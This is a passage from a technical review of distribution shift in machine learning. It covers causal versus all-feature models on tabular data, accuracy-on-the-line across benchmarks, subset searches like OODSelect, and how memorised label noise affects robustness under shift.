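| MLP | Training domain | 80.5% | 81.9% | 83.6% |
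| MLP | New domain | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |

For XGBoost, almost all of the gain in the new domain came from adding the arguably causal features, and the remaining features added only 0.3 points. For the MLP, the remaining features raised accuracy in the training domain by 1.7 points and lowered it in the new domain by about half a point, as one would expect if some of them were unstable. But these averages come from five random choices of settings, without tuning, so half a point could easily be noise.

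### How often the relation itself changes

Nastl and Hardt suggest a reason that using all the features might give the best predictions. Under covariate shift, where domains differ only in how often each combination of inputs occurs, the most accurate classifier for one domain is also the most accurate for the others.

Tabular data often don't fit that description. In 169 pairs of populations, such as Californians and residents of another state, models lost more than 8 points of accuracy when moved from one population to the other. A change in P(Y | X) was the main reason in 80% of these pairs. The share may be lower for milder shifts, since all of these pairs had large losses. Some changes in P(Y | X) also leave the best classification the same. If a person's true probability of earning over $56,000 falls from 80% to 60%, the best yes-or-no answer is still "yes", although a model that still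 predicts 80% is now too confident.

Reddy and colleagues measured concept shift in eight of the TableShift tasks, but their estimates can't be right as published. Seven are close to 2, while the mutual information between a yes-or-no outcome and anything else cannot exceed 1 bit. The other quantities they report give more plausible values through the identity

> I(Y; E | X) = I(Y; E) + I(X; E | Y) − I(X; E).

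For unemployment this gives 0.019 + 0.117 − 0.114, or about 0.02, and for public health insurance it gives 0.42. Concept shift therefore seems present in these tasks, but to very different degrees.

### What remains in dispute

All three groups agree that the results don't refute the worst-case theorem. Its premises fail in the recorded data, because causes are missing or the relation itself differs between places. Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller classes, which improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but did much less in California. Invariant causal prediction rejected every set of inputs in four of six tasks, which also suggests that the premises fail, although with large samples such a test will reject even a trivial difference.

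Nastl and Hardt think the burden of proof is now on supporters of causal methods to find real datasets where these methods predict better. Machlanski and colleagues reply that choosing features is only a small part of what causal reasoning offers, and that it can also help people anticipate which relations will change. That seems right, but a forecaster who wants to use causal reasoning this way needs knowledge about the particular change, not just a list of causes.

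The size of the change also affects whether causal features predict better. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features predicted better only when the shift was strong and affected the anticausal features alone. The threshold is lower in Machlanski and colleagues' simulation because the whole non-causal relation weakens at once. With many non-causal inputs, some will usually stay informative when others fail, so the threshold in real data is probably higher than one half.

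### What a test over time would need

Researchers could run this test on existing data split by date. The diabetes task, for example, uses American health surveys from 2015, 2017, 2019 and 2021. They could train on the 2015 and 2017 surveys and test on the 2021 survey, using the same sets of features and excluding the survey year.

For a convincing test, the researchers should classify features as causal or non-causal before looking at the later data, so that hindsight doesn't influence the classification. They should use several cutoff dates, and also train a model on later data with each set of features, to separate performance lost because the model is outdated from a change in how hard the outcome is to predict. They should report log loss as well as accuracy and correct for changes in how common the outcome is, because those changes will otherwise again make models with weak inputs look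 more fragile than they are.

The results also depend on the choice of tasks. If no important correlation changes between the periods, a model using all the features will almost always predict better than one using only causal features. Nastl and Hardt mention pneumonia as a case where causal reasoning might help. Hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment lowered their death rate below that of other patients. A model trained on the records would therefore predict a lower risk for patients with asthma, and would dangerously underestimate their risk if hospitals began sending them home. But asthma influences survival, so a model restricted to causal features might well keep it. To avoid the error, the model would also need a record of the treatment.

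*Causal Information Splitting* describes one small test in which models trained on US census data from before the COVID-19 pandemic predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 in 2021. The inputs were education, commuting time and government assistance. The pandemic plausibly changed how the last two relate to income, for example because many well-paid people stopped commuting.

The method trains models to predict a person's level of education from the features and builds new inputs from the results, instead of using commuting time or Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) directly. These inputs made predictions more robust, and sometimes more accurate, than using all the features or education alone. This is encouraging for causal reasoning about a particular change, but the result comes from a single task with an unusually abrupt shift. The method also reworks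 the non-causal features instead of discarding them, so its success isn't evidence that causal features alone predict better in later years.

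## Whether shift benchmarks can reveal reliance on spurious correlations

Nastl and Hardt's results fit a wider pattern. Methods designed to avoid unstable features rarely beat ERM on shifted data, and the models that are most accurate on held-out data from the training distribution usually do best after the shift too. Some researchers infer that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. That inference holds only if the benchmarks would have exposed models that relied on such correlations.

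### The evidence from benchmarks

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argued that researchers could not fairly compare the many alternatives to ERM because papers used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. Its testbed, DomainBed, ran nine algorithms on seven datasets under the same conditions, with three rules for choosing settings. Carefully tuned ERM matched or beat the best published results.

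Some of these tests were easy. In one, models had to recognise handwritten digits rotated to an angle not seen in training. At the first three angles, the best earlier method was right 95.3%, 98.7% and 98.7% of the time, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got 95.9%, 98.9% and 98.8% with empirical risk minimization (ERM). Rotating a digit doesn't make any cue misleading, so this test is a poor way to detect reliance on shortcuts.

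Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared many models on each of several shifts, including satellite images from later years. Higher in-distribution accuracy went with higher accuracy on the shifted data, and the relation was close to a straight line on the probit scale. This scale applies Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, to each accuracy. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2, which stretches out differences near 100%. Accuracy on the line means that, for some positive slope a and a small tolerance ε, every model satisfies

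> | Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) − a · Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) | ≤ ε.

The line can depend on how the models were trained. On wildlife camera photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch.

### How far a shortcut has to weaken

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, reply that most popular benchmarks don't contain the kind of shift that makes a shortcut harmful. An earlier abstract, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states that a test is useful only if the non-causal correlations with the label reverse in the shifted data or have a sufficiently reduced signal-to-noise ratio there.

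The yearbook example shows how much weakening is enough. Suppose that several models differ only in how they handle portraits where clothing and hairstyle disagree. Each follows the hairstyle in a share m of these portraits and the clothing in the rest. If the hairstyle is right in 90% of training portraits and a share q of later ones, then

> in-period accuracy = 0.75 + 0.15 m,
>
> later accuracy = 0.75 + (q − 0.75) m.

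Each extra point of in-period accuracy therefore changes later accuracy by (q − 0.75)/0.15 points. If q falls to 80%, the change is a gain of a third of a point, so the benchmark shows "accuracy on the line" even though the models rely on a cue that has weakened. At 75%, later accuracy does not change. At 60%, each extra in-period point lowers later accuracy by one point, although the hairstyle still indicates the correct label more often than not.

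When q is 80%, using the hairstyle still helps, and the benchmark correctly shows this. But it doesn't measure how much each model relies on the hairstyle or show what would happen if q fell further. Accuracy on the line is therefore evidence about harm under one shift, but only weak evidence about reliance.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to detect collapsed lungs that had learned to rely on chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. If a second hospital's images also came mostly from treated patients, a model that relied on tubes would do well there too. Testing it on images taken before treatment would reveal this reliance.

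Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection of datasets with real-world shifts, and found that most showed accuracy on the line. They recommend using benchmarks without this pattern and suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic. The coloured digits meet their condition by design, because the colour cue reverses in the test data.

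*NICO++* (2023) argues nearly the opposite, that a good benchmark should have a large covariate shift and only limited concept shift. The disagreement is partly about what to test. *OoD Bench* (2022) distinguishes diversity shift from correlation shift, in which the association between a cue and the label changes. A benchmark with large covariate shift tests whether a model can handle unfamiliar inputs, but it may not show whether the model relies on short-lived correlations.

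Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues are right that a benchmark without harmful shifts can't rank methods for avoiding shortcuts. But their point doesn't show that harmful shifts are common. If the benchmarks were a representative sample of real shifts, the lack of harmful shifts among them would be evidence that such shifts are rare. If researchers select benchmarks because ERM fails on them, we can't use the results to estimate how often ERM fails elsewhere.

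### Which models the benchmark compares

A benchmark can meet the reversal condition and still show accuracy on the line if all the models rely on the shortcut to the same degree. Suppose the hairstyle's accuracy falls from 90% to 60% and every model uses only the hairstyle, but the weaker models can't detect it in some portraits and have to guess. A model that detects it in half the portraits has an accuracy of 70% in-period and 55% later, while a model that detects it in all of them has 90% and 60%. The second model is more accurate in both periods. A model that used only clothing would have 75% in both periods, making it less accurate than the second model in-period but more accurate later. The researcher would have to include that model in the comparison to see this trade-off.

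Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, show that the choice of which models to compare can hide a trade-off between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy in real data. They used Camelyon17, a benchmark for detecting tumours in tissue images from different hospitals. They retrained the last layer of ten pretrained networks, using ten random seeds for each and training for one to ten epochs (passes through the data), which gave 1,000 ERM models. For nearly every pretrained network, models trained for longer had higher in-distribution accuracy but lower accuracy on images from a hospital not seen in training.

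The pattern disappeared when they plotted all ten networks on one graph, using only the models trained for ten epochs. These models had similar in-distribution accuracy but very different accuracy at the new hospital, so the points formed a vertical line.

To cover a wider range, Teney and colleagues also trained sets of 24 classifiers, penalizing those in each set for responding to the same features as each other. Some of these classifiers were more accurate than the ERM models at the new hospital but less accurate in-distribution. In several cases, accuracy at the new hospital rose with in-distribution accuracy up to a point, then fell as in-distribution accuracy rose further.

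Developers who choose models by in-distribution accuracy would discard classifiers that score lower on it before testing them on shifted data. Teney and colleagues raise this problem with *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023), which found no correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on shifted data. All the methods it tested had in-distribution accuracies of 98–99%, so there was almost no variation that could reveal a correlation.

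Teney and colleagues found inverse relations on four of five further datasets, including Waterbirds, but say it is difficult to estimate how common such cases are. Even if a better classifier exists, it doesn't help much unless a developer can identify it without labelled data from the new hospital.

### Searching for examples where better models do worse

Even when models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher accuracy on a shifted test set as a whole, the relation can be negative for some groups of examples within that set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, search for such groups with a method called OODSelect. They train hundreds or thousands of models on the same data and record which shifted examples each model classifies correctly. They then look for a subset of a given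 size on which the models' accuracy has as low a correlation as possible with their in-distribution accuracy.

Checking every subset is impossible, so the method gives each example a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to minimise

> correlation + λ (S − Σⱼ sⱼ)².

The penalty keeps the total weight close to S. The table shows the largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few unusual models affect it less.

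| Shifted data | Correlation, all examples | Share of examples in subset | Correlation in subset | Rank correlation in subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital system | 0.85 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments, new demographic group | 0.98 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 41% | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS, photographs from a new collection | 0.95 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
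| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita, new wildlife camera | 0.89 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches | 0.81 | 6% | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Only the chest X-rays have a subset with more than half the examples. For hospital 5 and the sketches, the rank correlation is positive, so a few unusual models probably produced the negative result.

An obvious worry is that a search over so many examples would find a negative relation by chance. A rough calculation shows that this is a serious problem for the models used in the search. Suppose that a model's in-distribution accuracy had nothing to do with which shifted examples it got right, and that the examples were independent and equally variable. With N models, about half the examples would still show a slightly negative relation by luck. If the search selected S of these, the correlation would be about

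> −1 / √(1 + πN / 2S).

For 1,080 models and 10,000 examples, the correlation is −0.92, but it would be close to zero on new models because the chance patterns would not recur.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues therefore use 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose its settings, and the remaining 20% to report results. For a selected subset of 10,000 chest X-rays, the correlation on these held-out models was −0.99, which chance of this kind can't explain. Random subsets of the same size had a correlation of 0.84.

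The held-out models resemble the others, since all 1,800 come from a few dozen architectures and share their training data. When the researchers excluded whole families of architectures from the search, the negative relation for X-rays weakened but did not disappear. They did not test whether the subsets could be recognised among new examples, which a hospital would need to know before using the result.

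A negative correlation can come from wrong labels rather than a shortcut. If a test image is mislabeled, better models will more often give the true answer and have it marked as an error. The researchers checked for this by selecting the examples that models most often got wrong, and found correlations mostly near zero. But the correlation for the smallest of these sets was exactly zero, probably because almost every model got every example wrong, so accuracy barely varied between models. For the 7,500 hardest X-rays, the correlation was −0.44.

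The X-ray collections also follow different annotation guidelines. A model that had learned the old guidelines more precisely could score worse under the new ones without using any shortcut, because the definition of the outcome would have changed.

The evidence that the subsets are meaningful groups is fairly thin. One category of lung-lining abnormality appeared in 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of X-rays overall. For other datasets, the researchers asked AI models to describe what distinguished the selected images. One suggestion for VLCS, which contains ordinary photographs of things like birds, cars and chairs, was "x-ray or radiographic". The researchers acknowledge that this approach did not give robust results.

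The search can fill out a subset with examples on which better models do slightly better, as long as the overall correlation stays below −0.3. So better models may do worse on fewer than 77% of the X-rays, even though the subset contains 77% of them. The correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost. It would be close to −1 even if accuracy on a subset fell smoothly from 80% for the worst model to 79% for the best.

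For vision-language models used without further training, the correlation on the selected examples was positive (0.62 to 1.00). Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn against interpreting this as robustness. These models had not been trained specifically on either set of images, or may have seen both during pretraining, so the comparison may not involve a shift from their training data.

### Memorised label errors

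Errors in the training labels can also make the relation negative. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks to recognise 30 kinds of object in satellite images. They added an artificial correlation between region and label to the training data, then tested the networks on the original test set, which lacked it. With clean training labels, networks that were more accurate in-distribution also did better on the test set. When they corrupted labels with probability 0.5, the relation became negative for networks that fitted the noisy labels perfectly. It stayed positive, though weaker, for networks that did not fit them all.

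Fitting wrong labels, like memorising the exceptions described earlier, puts weight on many irrelevant features. These weights do little harm on data similar to the training data, but a shift that changes many of those features at once can alter the model's prediction.

Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. In a simplified case, k irrelevant features each have a weight of 1. The shift moves each one by an average of γ in the direction of the wrong answer, with spread σ, and C is the classifier's largest output before the shift. If kγ is at least C, an example that was classified correctly before the shift becomes an error with a probability of at least

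> 1 − exp[ −k (γ − C/k)² / (2σ²) ].

For γ = 0.2, σ = 1 and C = 10, this is 39% with 100 irrelevant features and 99.8% with 400. More data can make the problem worse, because at a fixed error rate a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise. In their linear simulations with noisy labels, larger datasets raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered accuracy on shifted data.

In the image experiments, accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the shifted data were negatively related only when the training data contained both label noise and the artificial correlation. With clean labels, the negative relation did not appear even though the researchers had put a shortcut in the training data, so accuracy on the line does not prove that no shortcut exists. A negative relation is also ambiguous, because memorised label errors cause part of the drop in accuracy under shift.

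### What date-split data have shown

Most of the evidence in this dispute comes from changes of hospital, camera or image style, but some comes from satellite images taken at different times. *Focus on the Common Good* (2021) describes the satellite test set in WILDS as images from later years in countries that the training data also cover. Miller, Taori and colleagues found that models' accuracy on these later images is linearly correlated with their accuracy on images like those in the training data. But Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues point out that the later images don't reverse the correlations in the training data, so the test can't show what would happen if they did.

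Teney and colleagues trained a small language model with ERM and several alternatives on Wild-Time's research-paper task, which splits the data by date. They recorded accuracy after every epoch. Higher accuracy on papers from the training period tended to go with lower accuracy on later papers, both within each method and between methods.

Changing subject frequencies could explain part of this. Some of the alternatives balance the subjects or adjust for label shift, which can lower in-period accuracy and raise later accuracy if some subjects become more common, even when no word or phrase loses its connection with a subject. The trade-off within each method is harder to explain this way, but a model can learn the old frequencies more closely as training continues.

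Comparisons between architectures look more like accuracy on the line. The six portrait models from *Drift Happens* listed earlier rank in the same order in-period and later. But these models differ widely in general ability, which could hide a trade-off, as in the example of models that can't read every portrait.

None of these studies measured how often associations reverse over time rather than only weaken. The examples in earlier sections give mixed evidence. Classifiers trained on politicians' tweets from 2015 were no better than guessing by 2020, while portrait classifiers stayed well above guessing for decades. Even a cue that doesn't reverse can do harm, as in the yearbook example.

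When drift is gradual, the result can depend on how long the test period is. Suppose the hairstyle's accuracy falls by one point a year from 90%, while clothing's stays at 75%. Over the next ten years, the hairstyle's accuracy averages 84.5%, so each extra point of in-period accuracy raises later accuracy by 0.63 points. From the 16th to the 30th year, the hairstyle's accuracy averages 67%, and each extra point lowers later accuracy by 0.53 points. A benchmark that pooled all 30 years would show almost no relation between in-period and later accuracy.

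Researchers could detect this change by taking models that use the suspected cue to different degrees and plotting their in-period accuracy against their later accuracy, separately for each test year. The dates define the groups in advance, so this would avoid the main statistical problem with searching for subsets. Researchers would still have to check how the labels were made, because a failing shortcut and a new definition of the outcome could look the same in these plots.
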